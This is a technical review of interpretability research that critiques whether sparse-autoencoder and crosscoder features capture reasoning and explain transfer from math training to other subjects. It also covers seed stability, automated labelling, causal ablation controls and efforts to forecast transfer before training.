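Many of the individual cases are convincing. One feature was active on "First, I need to", whether the sentence went on to count marbles or to unlock a front door. It was inactive when the marble problem began instead with "Start by noting the 7 marbles". Another feature responded to words like "cube", "rectangle" and "accurately", and a description of a sculpture activated it.

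Other cases are more debatable. One feature was active on instructions for hikers crossing a mountain pass, which Gemini counted as non-reasoning text. But the instructions set out an ordered plan for reaching a goal, and a feature that represents such plans in any subject is what someone studying transfer hopes to find. Some paraphrases also seem to have removed the reasoning along with the original wording. In one original passage, the model reasons about which areas of AI research have had the most attention lately. What appears to be its paraphrase is only a statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature for planning an answer should be inactive on it.

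The zero out of 248 is also hard to interpret without a positive control. The language model could write up to 50 counterexamples of each kind for every feature, and a procedure that rejected every feature would have given the same result. One suitable control would be a feature for French text, which can be worded in any number of ways. If that feature passed the same procedure, with "French" in place of "reasoning", the zero would be much stronger evidence that the 248 features are not about reasoning.

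Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study on Gemma 3 12B, adding three top-ranked features one at a time at twice each feature's highest activation. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems without steering, and 6, 3 and 8 with the three features. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The largest drop, 24 points, is substantial, though the paper describes the results as minimal changes or degradations. Two of the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably left the model unable to give readable answers. Steering with a genuine reasoning feature at that strength might do the same, so the study is weak evidence for or against these features being about reasoning.

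### Why a sparse code might keep the word and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE would favour marker words. In their simplified model, the activation on a piece of reasoning is

h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction for a marker word and is the same in every passage. The vector g stands for everything that varies between passages, such as phrasing and the order of steps. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over n other directions. The SAE has a perfect dictionary with one feature for each direction, but each unit of activation adds a penalty of λ to its loss.

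Under this penalty, the best code shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. This shrinkage also made shared features look new in L1 crosscoders. Suppose that a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The marker word's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.8, however large n is. The varied part has the same total size but is split among n directions. With 25 directions, a typical coefficient is 1/√25 = 0.2, and about a third of the coefficients exceed the cut-off. With 100 directions, a typical coefficient falls to 0.1, and only about one in twenty exceeds it.

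The theorem turns this into a limit on how much of the varied part's squared length a sparse code keeps, on average:

share kept ≤ 2φ(u) / u, where u = (λ/b) × √n / 2

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. For n = 25, u is 1 and the limit is 2 × 0.242 / 1, or about 48%. For n = 100, u is 2 and the limit is 2 × 0.054 / 2, or about 5%. The exact formula in the proof gives smaller values, about 15% and 1%. The marker word keeps 64% of its squared length in both cases.

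SAEs that keep only the K largest coefficients have a similar problem. If the varied part spreads over 1,000 directions and the SAE can use 10 features, a second theorem shows that it can keep at most about 17% of that part.

The theorem depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model had one direction for "the last step was wrong", that direction would be as constant as the one for "wait", and a sparse code would keep it just as easily. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but it doesn't show that models represent reasoning that way. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

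### Groups of features and longer passages

The main objection to these results is that the criteria are too strict, and Ma and colleagues concede much of it. Models express reasoning partly through marker words, so a feature that tracks backtracking could also respond to "wait". That feature would fail the second criterion even if it carried useful information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning may be distributed over many features, which tests of single features can't detect.

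A group of features can identify backtracking more reliably than any one of its members. Suppose that five features are each active on 60% of backtracking passages and 20% of other passages, independently of one another. None of them would pass as a backtracking feature alone, but at least three of the five would be active on 68% of backtracking passages and only 6% of the others.

Another possibility is that SAEs usually process too little text at once. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they chose a feature and a detection cut-off, then tested both unchanged on new and rewritten passages. Their best SAE still recognised 66% of backtracking passages with the marker words removed, while two SAEs trained on single tokens recognised under 5%. The best SAE also mostly did not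 flag passages that kept the marker words without the reasoning.

This is good evidence that a single feature can track backtracking beyond its usual vocabulary, so the failures that Ma and colleagues found may come partly from the type of SAE. But Wang and colleagues tested only one base model, and only while it was reading text. Their feature detects a change of plan in a passage, which doesn't show that it makes the model change its own plan. A feature averaged over a long passage also can't show which token triggered a behaviour, so it is less useful for tracing a circuit.

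A feature that doesn't depend on particular words may still not be about reasoning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer. These features marked the punctuation before the answer, the verb that introduces it ("is" in English, "ist" in German) and the start of a new step, so they follow the layout of a solution rather than its logic.

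### Does another training run find the same feature?

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, a claim that this feature lets a skill transfer to a new domain depends partly on an arbitrary choice of seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. They matched the features of each pair one to one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both the direction it responds to and the direction it adds had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match's (within about 45 degrees). Only 30% of features were shared in an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% in one with 32,000 features on a much smaller model.

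Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with a fixed number of active features were less stable than those with an L1 penalty. This complicates model diffing because Minder and colleagues recommend a related rule, BatchTopK, to avoid the false "new" features that the L1 penalty creates. An investigator who follows that advice should probably train the crosscoder several times.

Small dictionaries are much more stable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature SAE on sentence averages with five seeds, 93% of features matched between runs. But a stable feature can still have the wrong label. A detector for "wait" might well appear in every run, since the theorem suggests that constant marker words are the easiest for a sparse code to keep.

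A feature that doesn't reappear in another training run may still reflect real structure in the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small older model. The features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. But as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Different sets of features can cover the same region, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. For a claim about a group of features, it therefore makes more sense to compare the regions that the groups cover than to match features one by one.

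### What an automatic label can establish

Researchers leave most of the labelling to language models because there are tens of thousands of features to describe. They then score each label, for example by asking a language model to use it to predict where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested these scores on models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. Such models have learned nothing, yet in many settings the labels for their features scored about as well as those for a trained model's features.

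The random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and a label like "the word 'wait'" predicts very well when such a feature activates. A high score therefore can't distinguish a word detector from a reasoning feature. Heap and colleagues suggest also measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. This variety increased in later layers of the trained models, while the random models' features did not become more complex.

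A feature that responds to a word used in reasoning may still not be about reasoning, because words have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that, depending on the layer, 18% to 33% of the features active on an ambiguous word responded to both of its meanings, and that a dictionary four times larger didn't help. A feature like this would respond both to "Wait, that's wrong" and to text about someone waiting at a door.

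Labels are even less reliable guides to what a feature does. *FADE* (2025) scored labels for SAE features in a Gemma model. The labels scored 0.57 to 0.80 on three measures of how well they matched the features' activity, but only 0.16 to 0.17 on whether changing the feature had the effect the label implied. For instance, features that Troitskii and colleagues found to be active before "wait" had effects ranging from returning to an earlier approach to repeating a word.

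There is also no correct answer to check a label against. *DECODE* (2026) notes that different language models often give contradictory explanations of the same feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which one explanation fits many features. Both problems add to the doubts about counts such as Hu and colleagues' 8.6% of features for reasoning, since another labeller might have drawn the categories differently. *SAGE* (2025) proposes treating each label as a hypothesis and having a language model test several explanations against the feature and revise them. That should catch some errors, but the investigator still has to decide which tests matter for the claim.

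### Checks before a claim about transfer

Suppose an investigator wants to claim that a "checks a step" feature explains why a maths-trained model improved at law. The cheapest checks come first:

1. **Write the label as a prediction.** Before testing, list passages from both subjects that should activate the feature and passages that shouldn't. "Checks a step" should cover a lawyer who tests a clause against a definition, but not a clerk who waits for a document.
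2. **Compare it with a word count.** If the number of marker words in a passage predicts the feature's activity just as well as the label does, the label should name those words.
3. **Insert the feature's favourite tokens into ordinary text.** Insert random tokens in the same positions as a control, and report large and small effects separately.
4. **Separate the words from the reasoning.** Remove the marker words from real reasoning, and keep them in text where the reasoning is gone. People who haven't seen the activations should confirm that each rewrite does what it is supposed to do.
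5. **Repeat this in the new domain.** A feature that tracks checking in algebra but only the word "however" in legal text can't support the claim.
6. **Retrain the dictionary with several seeds.** Keep the feature if it returns. If only the region around it returns, make the claim about a group of features.
7. **Test a group if no single feature passes.** Choose its members on one set of passages and test them on another, because a search through enough combinations will find one that fits by chance.
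8. **Remove the feature or group while the model answers new questions in both subjects.** Measure accuracy as well as wording, and compare the loss with that from removing other features that are equally active. If the model stops writing "wait" but answers just as many legal questions correctly, the feature doesn't explain the improvement.

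## Testing whether a shared set of features carries the transfer

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test of this kind on transfer from mathematics to other subjects. They argue that RL on mathematics strengthens a small set of features, and that these features improve the model's answers to questions about science, medicine and common sense. Removing the features from the RL-trained model made some of its correct answers wrong, and strengthening them in the base model made some of its wrong answers correct. But they didn't report what happens when other features are changed in the same way, and several of their results are close to what random answering would produce.

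### Two matched pairs of models

Shi and colleagues used the 47,000 mathematics problems from the controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues. For both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, they trained one copy by RL and another by SFT on a larger Qwen model's correct solutions. They tested all the models on mathematics and on five sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA, SciQ and ARC-Challenge cover mostly school science, HeadQA comes from exams for healthcare workers, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

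| Test | 4B base | 4B SFT | 4B RL | 7B base | 7B SFT | 7B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
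| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

RL beat SFT on every test. But the SFT learning rate was fifty times higher than RL's, and both used only one pass through the data. Ren and colleagues found that SFT often transferred better with more passes.

Outside mathematics, RL mostly produced small gains over the base models. The 4B model gained 30.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 11.0 on SciQ, but between 1.0 and 3.6 on the other three tests. The 7B model lost 1.5 points on CommonsenseQA and gained at most 4.4 on any of the other four.

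The most impressive result, the 30-point gain on CommonsenseQA, may have little to do with common sense. Each question has five options, so the 4B base model's 20.1% is about what a model would score by guessing or by choosing the same letter every time. A Qwen3 base model less than a sixth the size scores about 59% in *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which tests models in the question formats that suit them. The 4B base model probably knew many of the answers but failed to connect them to the right letters. If so, RL mainly fixed a problem with answer format.

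The scoring method also limits what the other tests can show. Shi and colleagues used a standard testing program that, by default, compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. The model writes no reasoning, so longer reasoning can't explain the gains. The default ARC-Challenge prompt also doesn't list the options. *Contextual Utility of Quantization Moves in Extreme Low-Bit LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen's own post-trained 4B model scores 85.3% when the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. That model had different training, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the format probably affects the score by far more than the 3.3 points that RL added.

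### Finding features on the questions that RL fixed

To compare all three versions of a model, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together. Each feature therefore has three directions. Their model attribution score (MAS) measures how much of a feature belongs to each model. For the RL model it is

MAS_RL = |d_RL| / (|d_base| + |d_SFT| + |d_RL|)

The bars denote a direction's size, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the three sizes are 1, 1 and 3, with 3 for the RL model, MAS_RL is 3/5 = 0.6. A feature that all three models use equally scores 0.33 for each. Many features scored high for the SFT model, but far fewer did for the RL model.

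The attribution score shows which model uses a feature, but not whether the feature helps with new tasks. For that, Shi and colleagues picked out the questions that the base model answers wrongly and the RL model answers correctly, which they call generalization-critical samples. They measured each feature's strength in both models at the last token of these questions, and averaged the difference:

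score_j = average of (f_j,RL − f_j,base) over the critical questions

Suppose a feature has strengths of 3, 2 and 4 on three critical questions in the RL model, and a strength of 1 on each of them in the base model. Its score is then (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2. The features selected for each task were those that scored more than 20% of the highest score on that task. Some tasks shared over 80% of their selected features. All five tasks shared 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model.

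This method doesn't search for words such as "wait", so it avoids one way that a word detector can pass for a reasoning feature. But it has no comparison group. A feature that was stronger in the RL model on every question, including those that both models get right and those that both get wrong, would score high on all five tasks even if it had nothing to do with success. Such features could explain the large overlap between tasks.

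The way Shi and colleagues measured the strengths could also create this pattern. The encoder learns to combine the activations of all three models, but they calculated the score using each model's part of the encoder separately, and those parts have different weights. Suppose both models have an activation of 2 in the relevant direction, and the encoder multiplies it by 1.5 for the RL model and by 0.5 for the base model. The feature's strength would then be 3 in the RL model and 1 in the base model, although the activations are identical. The same gap would appear in every task. Calculating the score on questions that both models answer correctly would show whether this happened.

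A difference in strength also doesn't show how much a feature affects the answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activation patterns alone generally can't determine what an intervention will do. They recommend multiplying the planned change by the slope of the model's output, as Troitskii and colleagues did for "wait". For example, a change of 4 with a slope of 0.01 has an expected effect of 0.04, which is smaller than the 0.3 expected from a change of 1 with a slope of 0.3. When Guo and colleagues removed single features from four models, slopes predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for activation patterns. Some of the 50 features may therefore do nothing, and the selection may have missed others that matter more.

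### What random answers would score

Shi and colleagues tested the selected features as a group. They set the features to zero in the RL models and to a fixed high strength of 3.0 in the base models. They also tried both changes on LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), two tests they had not used to choose the features.

They measured the effects only on critical questions, which were selected so that the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the score a model would get by choosing among the options at random.

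| Test | Features removed, 4B RL | Features removed, 7B RL | Features amplified, 4B base | Features amplified, 7B base | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 | 20–25 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 | 25 |
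| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 | 50 |

Because the base model starts at zero on these questions, its score can only stay the same or rise. An intervention that made its answers random would raise the score by about 25 points on a test with four options and 50 points on a test with two. The gains on LogiQA, which has four options, were 23.3 and 24.0 points, close to what random answers would give. The gains on PIQA, which has two, were well below 50 points.

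This form of the PIQA test can't support the causal claim. Each question has two options and the base model chose the wrong one every time, so any changed answer becomes correct. The gains of 28.2 and 32.9 therefore show only that amplification changed about three answers in ten. Removal has the same problem, since any change to the RL model's answers is an error.

The results are better on the tests used to choose the features. The 4B and 7B models both exceeded the random score on CommonsenseQA, SciQ and ARC-Challenge, and the 4B model also exceeded it on OpenBookQA. The largest margin was 30.6 points, for the 7B model on SciQ.

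The PIQA result is also some evidence against complete scrambling, which would have changed half of the answers. If amplification randomized the same share of answers on LogiQA as it apparently did on PIQA, the LogiQA gains would be only about 14 and 16 points, smaller than the actual gains. But LogiQA is hard, and if its options have similar probabilities, the same intervention could easily disrupt more answers.

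Even a gain above the random score may not show that these particular features matter, because the base model may have only narrowly missed many of the critical questions. Suppose it gives one wrong answer a probability of 31%, the right answer 30%, and the other two options 20% and 19%. A slight change during RL puts the right answer ahead, so the question counts as critical. Almost any change that weakens the base model's first choice would also put the right answer ahead. Such questions could be common on SciQ, where the 7B base model already answers 87% of the questions correctly.

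Shi and colleagues don't say how many critical questions each test had. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, RL gave the 7B model only about seven more correct answers. The reported changes of −20.0 and +40.0 are multiples of 20, which would fit a set of ten or fifteen questions, although a larger set could produce the same figures. With ten questions, a model choosing at random would get at least four right more than a fifth of the time.

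### Do SFT features settle early?

Shi and colleagues also claim that SFT establishes its features early in training, while RL keeps reorganising them. They saved five versions of each model during training and trained a separate crosscoder to compare each version with the base model. From each crosscoder, they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The SFT lists had many features in common, while the RL lists had almost none in common until late in training.

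However, Shi and colleagues warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable, which is why they built the three-model version. They don't explain how they matched features when they compared these lists.

If the crosscoders began training with the same random weights, some feature numbers might refer to the same feature in each crosscoder. The RL lists could still differ simply because many features have nearly equal scores. Suppose the top 50 SFT features have specificity scores between 0.8 and 1.0, and nearly all the others are close to 0.5. If retraining the crosscoder shifted scores by 0.02, the list would barely change. But if the top 50 RL features score between 0.56 and 0.58, with hundreds more just below, the same shift would replace most of the list, even if the model hadn't changed.

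The dataset *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* includes a check for this. The researchers retrained a sparse autoencoder on an unchanged model, using the same procedure as for the changing model, so any movement of the features must come from retraining. Shi and colleagues could do the same with a crosscoder before attributing the turnover in the lists to RL.

The crosscoders' L1 penalty is another source of error, because it can make shared features look new. It could also exaggerate the contrast between SFT and RL if it creates more false features when the two sets of activations differ more. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo tested crosscoders with the base model on both sides. When the activations were identical, none of the 12 crosscoders found a model-specific feature. When the activations came from two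 separate halves of the base model's data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in a real comparison between a base model and an RL-trained one. A systematic difference between the two sets of activations can therefore produce these features even when both sets come from the same model.

### What survives

RL on mathematics damaged other skills less than this particular SFT did. It probably also changed the model's features less, which is consistent with the smaller drift that Huan and colleagues measured. The objections to the causal test don't affect these findings.

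The selected features also influence answers on several subjects. As Shi and colleagues suggest, the base models may sometimes have had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it. The gains on SciQ are the best evidence for this. But the experiments don't establish that these 50 or 16 features carry the transfer, because the same number of unrelated features might have the same effects.

### Controls that would settle the claim

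**Matched random features.** For each selected feature, the investigator would pick a random one that is about as active and whose direction is about as long. Removing or amplifying many such groups, one group at a time, would show how much disruption to expect from any group of that size. Amplifying 50 features at once is a large change. If their directions have length 1 and are roughly perpendicular, raising them all from zero to 3.0 adds a vector about 21 units long, compared with 3 for a single feature.

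Fujisawa and Kondo ran a control of this kind on Qwen3-4B after RL on mathematics. Their model-specific features reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder with different seeds, but the effect of removing those features was not detectably more specific to the task than the effect of removing random features matched for size. They chose features by how much each model used them, rather than by activity on critical questions, and 100 paired tests could miss a modest effect. Their result therefore doesn't refute Shi and colleagues, but it makes the missing control more important.

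A random control can also strengthen a claim. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing three features made a model fill its text with bracketed letter codes. On one prompt this happened in 4 of 12 outputs, compared with 2 of 400 for steering along 50 random directions. This difference makes the result hard to attribute to general disruption.

If the intervention replaces activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the investigator should also run the crosscoder without changing any features. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, an RL-trained model named a suitable tool in 19% of its responses. Reconstruction alone raised this to 50% on average across 48 crosscoders. Without that baseline, an investigator could credit a feature with a gain that came from the reconstruction.

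Testing an intervention on all questions, not just the critical ones, also shows how many correct answers it spoils. Suppose a base model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and RL fixes another 100, which are the critical questions. Amplifying the features corrects 30 of those 100 and 40 of the remaining 500, but spoils 120 of the original 400. Accuracy on the critical questions rises by 30 points, while overall accuracy falls from 40% to 35%. A LessWrong post, *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, claims that steering usually breaks more answers than it fixes. Random answering would also be easy to recognise on the full set, because overall accuracy would fall towards chance.

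If the features carry transfer, they should have less effect on tasks that RL didn't improve. CommonsenseQA would be a useful test for the 7B model, which did slightly worse on it after RL. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes skills outside mathematics that declined after both SFT and RL, and these could be tested too. If amplifying the features helps as much on these tasks as on those RL improved, the features may affect multiple-choice answers in general.

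These tests would be more convincing if they gave the same result with a second crosscoder trained from a different seed. Matching the features' directions isn't enough, because matched features can have different effects when removed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared these effects in image models. In three settings, removing one feature closely reproduced the effect of removing its match for only 12% to 70% of pairs.

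### An explanation found after the result

Even if the features passed all these controls, the method wouldn't predict transfer. To find critical questions in medicine, an investigator has to give the medical exam to both the base model and the RL model and mark their answers. By then, the investigator knows whether the medical score rose, though the features might explain how it did.

The method also finds critical questions when there is no transfer. Suppose two models each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, but each gets 100 right that the other gets wrong. Their accuracy is the same, yet there are 100 critical questions from which to select "generalization" features. The 7B model's CommonsenseQA score fell after RL, but some of its answers still changed from wrong to right, and Shi and colleagues used those questions to choose features. Removing the final set of features lowered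 the score on those questions by 24.4 points, and amplifying them raised it by the same amount. These results look like evidence of transfer, but RL produced none on this test.

The LogiQA and PIQA tests are closer to prediction because Shi and colleagues chose the features before using those tests. But they report effects only on questions selected based on the models' results, and they did not estimate in advance how much RL would improve either score.

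*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) more clearly separates choosing a feature from testing it, because it reports tests of reasoning features on questions other than those used to choose them. A feature chosen on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, improved scores on school mathematics and on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, but not on GPQA itself. Assuming that a feature helps most in the subject where it was found would have led to the wrong prediction here.

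## Predicting transfer before it is measured

A forecast can use only what is available before anyone marks the trained model's answers in the new domain, which rules out the method Shi and colleagues used. Before training, an investigator has the base model, the training problems and perhaps some sample questions from the new domain. A forecast made from these could save a whole training run. After training, the investigator also has the trained model. A forecast at this stage saves only the testing, although it could still help identify a skill that nobody had thought to test.

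### Which features will fine-tuning change?

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to forecast transfer before training. It gives each subject an SAE-based transferability score (STS), which should be higher for subjects where fine-tuning will change the model's accuracy more.

They start by estimating which SAE features fine-tuning will shift. A language model can often pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Zhang and colleagues assumed that examples in the prompt shift roughly the same features as fine-tuning on such examples would. They put two worked solutions from the training data in front of other training questions and measured how much the strength of each feature changed:

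shift_j = average of (f_j with examples − f_j without examples)²

They kept the 100 features with the largest shifts.

To check this list, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with long solutions, and ran the same SAE on the model before and after. Of the 100 features that fine-tuning shifted most, 57 were on the predicted list. The SAE has 28,672 features, so two random lists of 100 would usually have none in common. The overlap was 62 when they trained on code and 57 when they trained on mental-health dialogues. A list of the 100 features most active on mathematical text would be a tougher comparison than a random list, because features with large activations tend to have large squared changes whatever the cause.

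The predicted features were also somewhat useful for training. Training only a small add-on that used 3,000 predicted features in each of five layers raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 74.7% to 76.9%. The same add-on with random features scored 74.0%, and full fine-tuning scored 81.3%.

### Working out the score

The next step is to measure how much each new subject involves the features on the list. The simpler version of the score adds up their strengths on questions from that subject:

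STS_act = average over questions of Σ f_j

The other version puts five worked examples from the subject in the prompt and adds up the squared changes:

STS_ICL = average over questions of Σ (f_j with examples − f_j without examples)²

Both sums include only the listed features. This invented case has three features and two subjects, and the list has room for two features. Each arrow goes from a feature's average strength without examples in the prompt to its average strength with them.

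| Feature | Mathematics | Squared change in mathematics | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra step | 1 → 4 | 9 | 3 → 5 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Unit of measurement | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Citing a statute | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 6 |

The mathematics examples shift the algebra and unit features most, so the list contains those two. The statute feature changes a lot when the prompt contains legal examples, but it is not on the list because the mathematics examples hardly affect it. STS_act is 3 + 2 = 5 for engineering and 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for law. STS_ICL is 2² + 2² = 8 for engineering and 0.5² + 0² = 0.25 for law. Both versions predict that training on mathematics will change accuracy more in engineering than in law.

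### How well the score did

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO and measured their accuracy in the 14 subject areas of the MMLU-Pro exam before and after training. The table gives the correlation between the score and the size of the change in accuracy.

| Model | STS_act | STS_ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

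The version with examples was more consistent, explaining 60% to 66% of the variation in each model. It also did well when the Qwen model was trained on code (0.77) or mental-health dialogues (0.71).

They compared the score with simpler measures for the Qwen model. Activations on the new subject's questions had almost no correlation with the change in accuracy (0.03), and similarity between activations on the training data and on the new subject had only a slightly higher one (0.11). Similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.61, but measuring it requires the fine-tuned model. These comparisons suggest that identifying the features that training will shift adds information.

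However, the correlations probably overstate how well the score would do on a full set of subjects. They come from subjects that Zhang and colleagues selected for having the largest and smallest measured changes. This leaves out the middle of the range, where subjects are hardest to rank, and nobody could make the selection before measuring the changes. The paper is also unclear about whether there were four such subjects or eight. If the score were unrelated to the changes, a correlation at least as strong as 0.78 would occur about one time in fifty with eight subjects, but about one time in five with four. Repeating the experiment three times gave nearly the same correlations but added no subjects.

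The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, which is to assume that one model will behave like another. Calculated from the changes the paper lists for 13 named subjects (leaving out a catch-all "other" category), the sizes of the changes in Llama correlate at 0.77 with those in Qwen. Someone who had fine-tuned Llama could therefore have predicted Qwen's changes about as well as the score did, without an SAE. Most of that agreement comes from engineering, which changed most in both models. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.47. The score's correlations may depend on engineering in the same way.

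### A forecast of size

The score predicts how much accuracy will change but not whether it will rise or fall, because squaring discards the sign of each feature's shift, and Zhang and colleagues compared the score with absolute changes in accuracy. If engineering has an STS_ICL of 8, for example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% would fit the score as well as a fall from 50% to 40%.

In their experiments, nearly all the changes were losses. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the Qwen model lost 9.8 points in engineering and 0.2 in law, and the largest gain by any of the three models in any subject was 1.5 points. Qwen even lost 2.9 points on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, although it gained 6.6 on the separate set of competition problems. The score has therefore been tested mainly as a predictor of losses. Whether it can predict which subjects will improve is an open question, because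 these experiments produced almost no improvement.

It may still be useful as a warning. The researchers added 220 engineering and law examples to the training data, divided in proportion to the two subjects' scores. The resulting model performed evenly in both subjects and kept most of its gain in competition mathematics, scoring 80.1% compared with 81.3% without the extra data. But they had chosen engineering and law because they already knew these subjects had lost the most and the least.

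The score also combines 100 features into one number per subject, so it can't show whether a model will get better at checking its work or worse at following instructions. An investigator could look at which features contribute most to a subject's total. A language model sorted the listed features into mathematics, code and dialogue and put 93% under mathematics, but such broad labels reveal little about how training will change a model's behavior.

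### Why it fails for reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also trained the Qwen model by RL on competition problems. The score then correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy, and the predicted features overlapped much less with the ones RL actually shifted. When they computed the score from the shifted features instead, the correlation became strong again. The scoring step therefore seems to carry over to RL, but the step that predicts the features doesn't.

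They explain that RL gives the model no example answers to imitate, so the worked solutions they put in the prompt were a poor guide to what it would learn. Since RL reinforces the model's own successful attempts, some of those attempts might make better examples. For now, anyone who wants to use the score with RL has to train the model first and then compare its features with the base model's. This still avoids testing the trained model in every subject, but it can't help a developer decide whether to train the model.

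### Attention patterns that reveal a rule

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made their forecasts after training. They trained 270 very small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. Under the first rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The second also requires proper nesting, so closing brackets must never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

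The two rules give different answers for a string such as "())(". The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because the running count of opening minus closing brackets (1, 0, −1, 0) falls below zero at the third bracket. No string of this sort appeared in training. All the models classified familiar strings almost perfectly, but their answers on the new ones varied widely with model depth, training settings and chance.

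Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow on the new strings, using only familiar ones. They looked for attention heads that separate positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, like the third bracket in the example, from the rest. They expected a model with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed it on most of the new strings.

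The table compares this forecast with two others on models held out for testing. Each number is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecast based on | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
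| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When other models with the same settings were available, the settings alone gave the best forecast. Attention patterns gave a better forecast only when the forecaster had not seen the model's combination of depth and regularisation (a penalty on large weights). A developer with a new training recipe is closer to this second situation, but the comparison covers only six such combinations.

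### Predictive without being the cause

To test whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted, the researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string. Some heads always attend more to the positions where closing brackets are ahead. Models with these heads became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected if the heads helped. In other heads, the positions that receive more attention depend on how the string ends. Models with these heads became better at following the rule, so the heads had been hindering them. Yet both types predicted nesting about equally well.

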